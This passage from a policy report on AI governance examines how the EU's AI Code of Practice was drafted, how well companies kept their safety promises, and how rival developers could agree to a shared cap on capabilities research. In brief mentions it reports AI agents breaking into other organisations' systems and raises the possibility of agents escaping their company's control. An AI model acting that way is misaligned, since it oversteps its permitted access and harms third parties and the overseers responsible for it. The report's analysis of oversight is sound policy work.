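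The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes how the Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session online on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. They published a first draft that autumn, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. Participants could comment on each draft in meetings or in writing, normally within two weeks. The final text was due by 2 May but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the Act's rules for these models took effect.

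Developers also had their own workshops with the experts. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes a different process for everyone else. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions through an online tool and voted for their favourites. They could not unmute themselves, and the AI Office normally answered only the top ten questions. The European Commission had promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops, but sources told the campaigners that participants never received them. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, and the organisers told them then that only minor changes were possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared that the Code would be even weaker without them.

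The Commission's own description confirms the separate workshops reported by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous interviews. Google complained, correctly, that other participants heavily outnumbered developers, but that matters less if developers have better access to the people writing the text. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that members of the European Parliament objected because most developers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes.

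The main changes between drafts were:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A mandatory risk to assess in the second draft, optional in the third | Not on the list by name, though developers must consider whether other risks are systemic |
| Copyright checks on datasets bought or borrowed from others | Full checks in the second draft, "reasonable efforts" in the third | Deleted |
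| Outside evaluation of the riskiest models | Weakened in the third draft | Required, unless a model is similarly safe to one that already complies |
| Reports on systemic risks | Public transparency in some form | Full reports to the AI Office on release, with public summaries |

Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, also count whistleblower protection among the losses. Company lobbying probably explains some of the changes. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to become an optional risk, and it became one in the third draft. But COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for wider access to culture and knowledge, reports that every category of participant had criticised the copyright checks. The final Code restored some of what the third draft had weakened. WITNESS, a human rights group that had objected to the third draft, called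 the final version more balanced, although it still thought the private sector's interests had taken priority. Industry was unhappy too, and CCIA Europe called the burden on developers disproportionate in *AI Act* (2025).

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. Meta announced in February, five months before the text was final, that it would refuse to sign, and it did refuse. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

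The Commission now uses the Code to assess compliance, and for signatories it focuses on whether they follow it (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million and restrict access to their models (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, asking developers that had not signed the Code to show that they complied in another way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

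A company that signs can still face questions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

### Why only one text won signatures

The legal threat behind Do Not Track was weak. Senator Jay Rockefeller reintroduced a bill in 2013, and the head of the FTC called a working system "long overdue", but Congress passed nothing. Without a new law, the FTC could act only against companies that publicly promised to follow a privacy code and then broke that promise, so the safest course for advertisers was to promise nothing. By contrast, an AI developer that left the EU talks would still have been subject to the AI Act. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) also pointed out in *How US Firms Are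 Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission could make the Code the official standard without the companies' signatures.

However, a law in the background does not guarantee a useful text. EU data protection law had encouraged industries to submit codes of conduct for approval since 1995, but Tene and Hughes found that only one had been submitted at European level in nearly twenty years. Members of the Do Not Track group discussed using the signal to manage people's consent under the GDPR, the EU's stricter privacy law, but W3C closed the group less than eight months after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Companies could comply with the GDPR without Do Not Track. The AI Code, by contrast, offered developers less paperwork and more legal certainty, just before their new duties began.

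The power to finish a draft also mattered. The EU's experts could write a final text without everyone's consent, which explains why the EU had one by July 2025. But at W3C, the advertisers left when the chairs chose a draft over their objections. The AI Act is therefore the best explanation for why most leading developers signed the EU's text.

Cost is another possible explanation. Do Not Track would have limited the data that advertisers depended on, while most of the Code concerns documentation, testing and security. Collective restraint in AI would be more like Do Not Track, since it would limit something central to the companies' business. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the law from the effect of the cost.

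Relying on signatures can also let big companies use a refusal as leverage. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that this happened with the Code because some people in the EU had come to judge it by whether those companies signed. A convener should say from the start that it will publish a text with or without the companies' approval.

### From shared facts to a first draft

Staff should begin with **shared facts**, in a short paper that separates what participants agree on from what they dispute and what nobody knows. The Do Not Track group reached this stage too late. An advertising representative claimed that an American accounting law required companies to keep detailed browsing records for up to seven years. The chairs invited two speakers from the accounting firm Deloitte to explain the law, but the group had already been meeting for about eighteen months, and even after their explanation it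 did not agree. In AI talks, staff could ask early on how much computing power safety research needs and whether a cap on capabilities research would interrupt it.

The convener must decide whether to open these meetings to the public. Open meetings let outsiders check what participants say and make private deals harder, but companies reveal less in public and some speakers play to the audience. Participants are more candid in closed meetings, but people who were not there have to trust the summary. A reasonable compromise is to stream the sessions on shared facts and close the smaller meetings that follow.

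In **separate meetings by group**, participants can work out their priorities without a large company dominating the discussion. But positions may harden, or one group may get a private channel to the drafters. The EU's workshops for developers followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not who said it. This arrangement can be fair if every group gets equal time with the drafters before drafting starts and everyone receives minutes within five days. A published list of participants also helps people find allies. In the EU talks, a representative of European writers had to copy names from her screen and look them up.

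Neutral drafters then write **the first draft**. A single text gives everyone the same thing to amend, but its drafters decide where the argument starts. Rival drafts make the differences plain, but each side becomes attached to its own version and someone eventually has to choose. The drafters could write one text and print alternatives side by side for no more than three disputed clauses. For example, they might list both 30% and 50% of a company's computing as possible caps on capabilities research.

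Everyone who handles the text, including support staff, should declare their interests, because even an honest summary can leave out a point that its author considers minor. The Commission hired three organisations as consultants to help with the Code, and sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments. All three had ties to companies that develop AI models. Euronews (2025) reported that campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest in June 2025.

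### Comments, revision and dissent

Participants send written comments, and the convener publishes them with a reply to each point so that everyone can see who asked for what. The public learned of the identical requests from Google and Microsoft only because campaigners had seen their confidential papers. Some companies will say less if their comments are public, so the convener can accept a confidential annex as long as the published part states the request. In the EU process, participants had 19 days to comment on the third draft. Three full weeks would be fairer to small organisations, which often relied on one or two people.

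During revision, the drafters should mark every change and note which comments led to it. They also need a deadline, which concentrates effort but can rush small groups and reward anyone who prefers no text, since they only have to stall until it passes. Talks without a firm deadline can go on almost indefinitely. In 2013 Mayer wrote that the Do Not Track group was 18 months behind schedule "with no end in sight", according to AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocates Reach For Cyanide Pill On ‘Do Not Track’ Process*. A convener can remove the reward for stalling by announcing that the drafters will complete the text themselves and list the disagreements if participants have not agreed by the deadline.

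The convener has to decide how participants approve the final text. Consensus makes companies more likely to follow the text, but it gives each participant a veto and encourages vague wording. Voting avoids the veto, but the outcome depends on who has seats. In the 60-seat plan, developers of all kinds hold 18 seats and everyone else holds 42. A two-thirds majority is 40, so the others could approve a text that every developer rejects, and the developers could block a text with only three allies.

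Participants could say whether they support each clause, support it with reservations or oppose it, rather than casting a single vote on the whole text. The convener would publish the results by group, so a government could see, for instance, that unions and evaluators support a waiting period while open-weight developers oppose it. Any participant could add a dissent of up to two pages. Developers would send their answers separately, in keeping with the antitrust protocol, and would say only whether a government should adopt each clause.

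### Judging confidential evidence

Developers will base some of their arguments on evidence that they don't want rivals or the public to see. The EU Code deals with this by giving the AI Office full reports on systemic risks and the public a summary. Outside evaluators also get access to the most capable versions of a model. But Torchio and Goodger point out that developers don't have to provide the full report until they release a model, which would be too late for a limit on the internal use of new models.

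A private convener cannot demand evidence, but it can refuse to rely on claims that nobody outside the company has checked. One way to check them is to appoint a panel of three reviewers. Developers would choose one, civil society groups and unions would choose another, and those two would choose the third. The panel would work as follows:

1. The developer states its claim in a form that it is willing to publish, such as "A 30% cap on capabilities research would delay our work on monitoring agents by six months."
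2. The reviewers list the records they want before the developer offers its own selection.
3. They sign a confidentiality agreement, read the records on the developer's premises and question the staff who produced them.
4. They publish a finding that the evidence supports the claim, partly supports it, does not support it or is too incomplete to judge.
5. The developer may remove trade secrets and dangerous technical details from their report, but it cannot change the finding. The reviewers say what kind of material it removed and whether the finding depends on it.

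Suppose the records show that the monitoring team uses 4% of the company's computing power and that the company classes the team's work as safety research. The cap would not apply to that work, so the panel would find the claim unsupported. It could publish that finding without the 4% figure. If the developer refuses to show its records, the drafters should treat the claim as an opinion.

Participants would still have to trust three people, and a company could hide records that the reviewers did not know to ask for. The signatories of an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) have a similar concern about the AI Act. They say its most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

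### An illustrative 24-week timetable

This timetable is for the 60-seat consultation and uses the six meeting days already in its budget. The numbers are illustrative.

| Weeks | Work | Meeting days | What the convener publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Staff interview participants and collect evidence | 0 | Participant list, rules and a draft paper on the facts |
| 5–6 | Open sessions on shared facts | 2 | Revised paper, with disputes marked |
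| 7–8 | Separate meetings by group | 1 | Minutes within five days |
| 9–11 | Drafters write the first draft and reviewers examine confidential evidence | 0 | First draft and the reviewers' findings |
| 12–14 | Drafters explain the text and participants comment in writing | 1 | All comments |
| 15–17 | Drafters reply and revise | 0 | Replies and a second draft with changes marked |
| 18–20 | Participants discuss the disputed clauses and comment again | 1 | Second round of comments |
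| 21–22 | Drafters finish the text, with or without agreement | 0 | Final text and replies |
| 23–24 | Participants state their positions and write dissents | 1 | Positions by group, and dissents |

The schedule is tight. The EU took about 40 weeks from its opening session to the final Code, though it had far more participants and a much longer text to write. A walkout could add up to 51 days under the replacement rule, so the convener should have money for at least eight extra weeks.

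The work would need about eight full-time staff: a director, two researchers, three drafters and two organisers. If each of the 60 participants makes ten comments on the first draft and each comment takes 15 minutes to answer, the drafters will need 150 hours, or 50 each. That leaves time to revise the text within three weeks. At $3,000 per person per week, the staff would cost $576,000 over 24 weeks. With $150,000 for the chair, antitrust lawyer and reviewers, and the $218,400 already budgeted for participants, the total would be about $944,000, before venues and any extension.

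The director should watch for these signs of trouble:

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| A group leaves, or several of its members miss two meetings in a row | Ask why within a week and publish the answer if the group agrees. Correct any unfair procedure before seeking replacements. |
| Drafts only soften | Count the changes that strengthen and weaken each obligation. If more than three quarters weaken it, the drafters explain the pattern publicly and reopen those clauses for comment. |
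| Participants find new wording that nobody requested in a meeting or a comment | Remove it until the drafters explain where it came from and others have had a chance to respond. |
| Some participants see a draft early | Send it to everyone at once and extend the comment period by the same number of days. |
| The same factual dispute comes up at three meetings | Ask an outside expert to report within two weeks, then let the drafters proceed on that report. |
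| One company changes the situation on its own, as Microsoft did | Hold an extra session within a week to decide whether the draft needs to change. |

Softening a clause can be reasonable, because the first draft may have been unworkable. The director can use the count only to find clauses to examine. The original wording was probably a mistake if unions, evaluators and developers all asked for a weaker clause. If only developers asked and the replies don't explain the change, other participants have good reason to suspect that someone settled the matter outside the sessions.

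## Whether AI companies kept earlier promises

AI developers have made several sets of safety promises since 2023, mostly in talks with governments. They have partly kept their promises to test models and publish documents, but no developer appears to have carried out a promise to stop, and Anthropic has withdrawn one. Some promises apply only if rivals behave in a certain way, so a company can keep them without slowing down.

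### The 2023 commitments to the White House

In July 2023, four months after the open letter asking for a pause, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws and publish what their models can and cannot do, though none promised to slow or stop development.

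The White House settled the text with the companies and said it had consulted 20 other governments. Civil society had little part in it. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* pointed out that the text did not provide for civil society oversight and was vague about enforcement and timelines. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin, who runs public policy at the browser maker Mozilla, called the text a good but small step and asked for campaigners and academics to be included in the discussions.

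The promises were loosely worded. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company whose next model merely matched GPT-4 had arguably promised nothing about it. The September version instead compared each new model with the same company's best existing one. Some promises were too broad to test, such as the commitment to "generally" protect children and advance privacy.

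In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure compliance by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

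The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. The weakest areas were:

- **Protecting model weights**, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits its other results. If five companies scored above zero and none scored more than two thirds, the average cannot exceed 20.8%.
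- **Rewarding outsiders who report flaws**, where the average was 34% and eight companies scored zero.
- **Sharing information with the government**, one of the 30 indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and companies may have good reasons to keep their security measures private. But the scoring was generous in places. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling them, and Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

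The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance and require companies to publish it, for instance in a report six months later.

### The promise to stop made in Seoul

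The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced with 16 companies in May 2024, went further. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out its thresholds for severe risks and what it would do if a model reached them. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

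This was a promise to stop, but each company could choose its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them. In the text, companies were asked to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and civil society were involved in these judgements.

METR counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies in 2025. All 12 had signed in Seoul, so 60% of the 20 signatories had done what they promised, though some did so late. Mistral and Zhipu AI were not on METR's list. xAI had published only a draft by the time of the summit. It said it would finish the policy within three months but took six.

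Publishing a framework did not guarantee openness about each model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a safety document for it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The two sides could disagree partly because the commitments set no deadline for reporting on a new model.

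The frameworks differ much more in how they define a stop. The table uses versions that were in force in 2025.

| Company | When it would stop | How firm the promise was |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches a "critical" capability before the company has specified adequate safeguards | Development halts |
| Meta | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and the company cannot reduce the risk | Development stops |
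| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a capability threshold and available safeguards may not be enough | The response "may" include a hold on development or release |
| Anthropic | The company cannot put in place the safeguards required for a model's capabilities | Training pauses |

OpenAI's framework has the most exact trigger for the danger that worries Anthropic, AI self-improvement. One sign that self-improvement has become critical is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. This fivefold speed-up is far above the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic in November 2026, so a company could accelerate a great deal before this test required it to stop.

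Meta's wording has a different weakness. If a rival's model could already help someone cause the same catastrophe, Meta's model would not "uniquely" enable it. Once one company had released a dangerous model, the others could therefore no longer have a duty to stop.

No developer appears to have announced halting training because a model crossed a threshold in its framework. Perhaps no model has crossed one, but outsiders cannot easily check because the companies run the tests and interpret the results. OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in September 2026, but that was a smaller sacrifice than halting development.

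### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic made its promise in September 2023, before the Seoul summit and without a consultation. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

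The policy led Anthropic to add stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The company took this precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. But eight days before the release, it had loosened the security standard that the model had to meet, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model.

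On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed the promise to pause. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- **No consensus.** The industry had not come to agree about the risks as Anthropic had hoped, according to Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*.
- **The danger of stopping alone.** If careful companies paused and others did not, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".
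- **Competition and a lack of rules.** The company mentioned "heightened competition" and the absence of effective regulation, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some outside review of those reports. A separate appendix covers commitments related to competitors. *Time* reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

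The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. The criticism is fair in one important respect, because the promise was supposed to matter when competition made stopping difficult, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors.

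Anthropic announced the change and explained why it made it, and there is no public evidence that it had secretly ignored the old rule. But rivals deciding whether to trust Anthropic in a joint pause will remember that it wrote the policy, interpreted it and could change it. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July 2026, according to its list of versions. If Anthropic signed a pause agreement, the other parties should insist that no company can amend its own obligations.

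### Promises that depend on rivals

Other companies had written similar exceptions into their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, say so publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the danger. Google DeepMind wrote that its decision to adopt the protocols in its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. By 2025 Anthropic had also written in its policy that it might lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

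These clauses are understandable, because a company that follows strict rules while a careless rival releases the same capability loses customers and prevents little harm. But the clauses also mean one careless company can weaken everyone's safeguards, and each company decides for itself whether a rival has been careless.

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to join a verified slowdown, so restraint by rivals would lead it to show more restraint itself. The statement is untested because no such slowdown exists. It is a better basis for negotiation than a promise to stop alone, but the condition is hard to meet. Suppose a company will stop only if all four of its rivals do. If each rival is 90% likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The real chance could be much lower, because every company would be waiting for the rest.

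A convener should therefore ask each developer to state exactly the conditions under which it would pause. "We will pause if others do" does not specify which others, who would confirm that they had paused, or how soon the company would follow.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The newest set of promises dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company training or deploying frontier models should have:

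1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

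The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The Accord creates no legal duty and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the document's main author. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), he got the idea while talking to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. He circulated a draft, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped shape. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder attended the signing lunch, but neither company signed. The published accounts of the drafting do not mention any union, advocacy group, independent evaluator or foreign government.

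A few executives drafted the Accord in about a week, far less time than a 24-week consultation would take, and still won over Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and had resisted a coordinated slowdown. Meta probably signed because the Accord committed it to so little. None of the reported terms limits the speed of development, the computing used for research or the release of a model. Companies are expected to fix problems that their auditors find, but they can keep working while they do so.

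In early December, the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. The list comes from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
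| End of December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when |
| End of January 2027 | Put basic internal standards for those controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance |

These promises are more exact than those of 2023, because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. They are much less specific about the quality of the audit. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company that "aims" to hold a board meeting by a deadline can miss it without breaking its promise.

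Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Görgen (2026) adds in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audit reports or can impose sanctions. When reports go only to a company's own board, outsiders may never learn whether the company complied, which is the same problem that Wang and colleagues found in 2023.

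The signatories and their allies disagree about what should come next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei both called the Accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reported that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

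### Whether voluntary promises lead to law

Supporters can defend weak promises as preparation for stronger rules. Companies learn how to test models and write safety frameworks, and legislators can then require every company to do what the best ones already do. Common Dreams reported that when AI companies made the White House commitments in 2023, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wanted Congress and regulators to add enforceable rules. The defence depends on whether laws follow and which promises they include.

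Several governments have followed companies' voluntary commitments with legal requirements. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments remained. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU proposed its law in 2021, before any of these frameworks existed, so they could have influenced its details but not the decision to legislate.

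SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, supports the defence best. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report serious incidents. By METR's count, 40% of the Seoul signatories had not kept their promise to publish such a framework. The law made that promise a legal duty for the biggest developers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But it largely lets each company decide what its framework contains. A developer can delete a promise to pause as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

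American legislators have had much less success writing promises to stop into law. A stronger Californian bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in the summer of 2024, months after promising in Seoul not to deploy models above their own risk thresholds. They also had other objections, including a preference for federal rules. California's governor vetoed the bill. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on release in the RAISE Act, but the version the governor agreed to sign left it out.

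The EU has come closest to making these promises to stop enforceable. Under its Code of Practice, a signatory should not proceed with a model if it finds the systemic risks unacceptable, although the signatory sets the criteria for that judgement. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

A US federal testing scheme is harder to judge. Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), sees some continuity with the testing promises of 2023. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. If that is right, a voluntary promise to test models has become a power to hold back their release. In ARI's *Coalition Letter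 re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked the administration to publish the framework. The administration has kept it confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or what would lead the government to block one.

The defence therefore holds fairly well for publishing and testing, but poorly for stopping. Participants in a consultation who want a pause to become law should draft the legal duty themselves, including the threshold and the official who applies it, because existing company practice gives legislators very little to copy on stopping.

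## Making a shared limit hold

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly out of concern that careful companies would stop while careless ones carried on. A conditional commitment addresses this concern by having each company sign the same text but requiring nothing of it until enough others have signed. The example below assumes that the companies have legal clearance, since competitors who exchanged such promises without it would risk an antitrust case.

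### Five developers and an 80% threshold

Suppose five developers own all the computing power at the frontier, and each uses 60% of its own for capabilities research. The agreement would cut that to 30% once developers holding at least 80% of the combined computing power have signed. The last two columns of the table show each developer's capabilities research as a percentage of the combined computing power.

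| Developer | Share of computing | Share held by the other four | Can block alone? | Research under the limit | Research without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 66% | Yes | 10.2% | 20.4% |
| B | 26% | 74% | Yes | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| C | 18% | 82% | No | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| D | 13% | 87% | No | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| E | 9% | 91% | No | 2.7% | 5.4% |

The limit needs the signatures of A, B and at least two of the three smaller companies, C, D and E. If D and E both refuse, for example, the others hold only 78%, which is not enough.

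That lets one company stay outside, and C, D and E would each like to be the one. If C stays out while the others sign, it does 10.8 points of research against A's 10.2, although A has almost twice as much computing. The limit would still cut the five companies' combined research from 60% to 35.4%, but the leaders might not accept being overtaken. If all three smaller companies hold out, hoping to be the exception, the limit never takes effect.

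Raising the threshold to 95% means E can no longer stay out while the limit binds the others. But E, with 9% of the computing power, can then block the limit for everyone, and may demand large concessions in return for signing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has this problem. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and thirty years later some of them still have not.

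Once the limit starts, the largest company gains most from cheating secretly. By ignoring the limit, A adds 10.2 points of research and E adds only 2.7. Even 5% of A's computing, if hidden, is 1.7 points, more than half of E's entire research programme under the limit. Inspectors should therefore spend most of their time at the biggest companies.

The text also needs a rule for leaving. It could release everyone if the remaining signatories' share drops below 80%, so that no company has to keep to the limit while the leader ignores it. Under that rule A or B could end the limit by leaving, but a notice period of, say, 60 days would give the others time to respond. An independent auditor would have to measure the shares on a fixed date and again every few months, because companies buy computing quickly.

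In an assurance game, companies keep racing because each fears being the only one to stop. A threshold removes that risk, but it is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each signatory still gains by cheating once the limit is in force. Chemical producers, nuclear operators and makers of ozone-destroying gases all had to deal with companies that could gain by doing less than they had promised.

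### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies everywhere came under suspicion, including those with better safety records. Canadian producers responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. The association required every member to pledge to follow the programme's principles and its codes of practice on subjects including pollution, plant safety and transport. In the early years the companies assessed their own progress, with no outside checks.

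King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used a federal inventory of toxic chemical releases reported by American factories, and measured each factory's releases against the level expected for its size and industry. They then compared members with chemical companies that had not joined, from 1987 to 1996.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. This would not count against the programme if it had helped them improve faster, but members improved more slowly than non-members. The association could truthfully say that its members' emissions were falling, but so were non-members' emissions. It had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes, and King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

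Later research by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger supports the finding on pollution. In one study, they estimated that participation raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In another, however, they estimated that it cut accidents by about two thirds. A likely explanation is that an accident is expensive for the company that has it, while routine pollution mostly harms neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI code might work fairly well for preventing an embarrassing escape by a company's agents, but much less well for slowing research that the company profits from.

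The association eventually required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. By then the programme was well over a decade old.

### INPO: inspection by peers

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, another accident could have turned the public against every American utility that owned a reactor. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

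INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes staff from other companies' plants who are experienced enough to recognise poor practice, and they watch operators at work for about two weeks. INPO then grades the plant and presents the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how much executives disliked doing badly in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer adds financial pressure by requiring INPO membership and considering the grades when it sets premiums. Its other members would pay for a careless operator's accident, so they have a reason to want honest grades.

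The results look good. In 2010 James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the Deepwater Horizon oil spill commission that automatic shutdowns at a typical plant had fallen from about seven a year in the early 1980s to none. Ellis was not a neutral witness, and INPO cannot take all the credit because government rules had also become stricter.

Peer pressure also needed government support. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing report on its management, and its two most senior executives soon left. Even with a regulator's backing, inspections can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found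 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

The biggest difference from AI is that the utilities of the 1980s mostly served separate territories and did not compete for customers, so they could show one another their control rooms without losing business. The Deepwater Horizon commission noted this when it recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, where companies do compete and guard their technology. An AI version of INPO would need independent inspectors, because it could not send OpenAI's engineers to inspect Anthropic.

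### The Montreal Protocol: making it costly to stay out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It promised to stop if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but spent the next decade arguing that the evidence was too weak. It also cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s.

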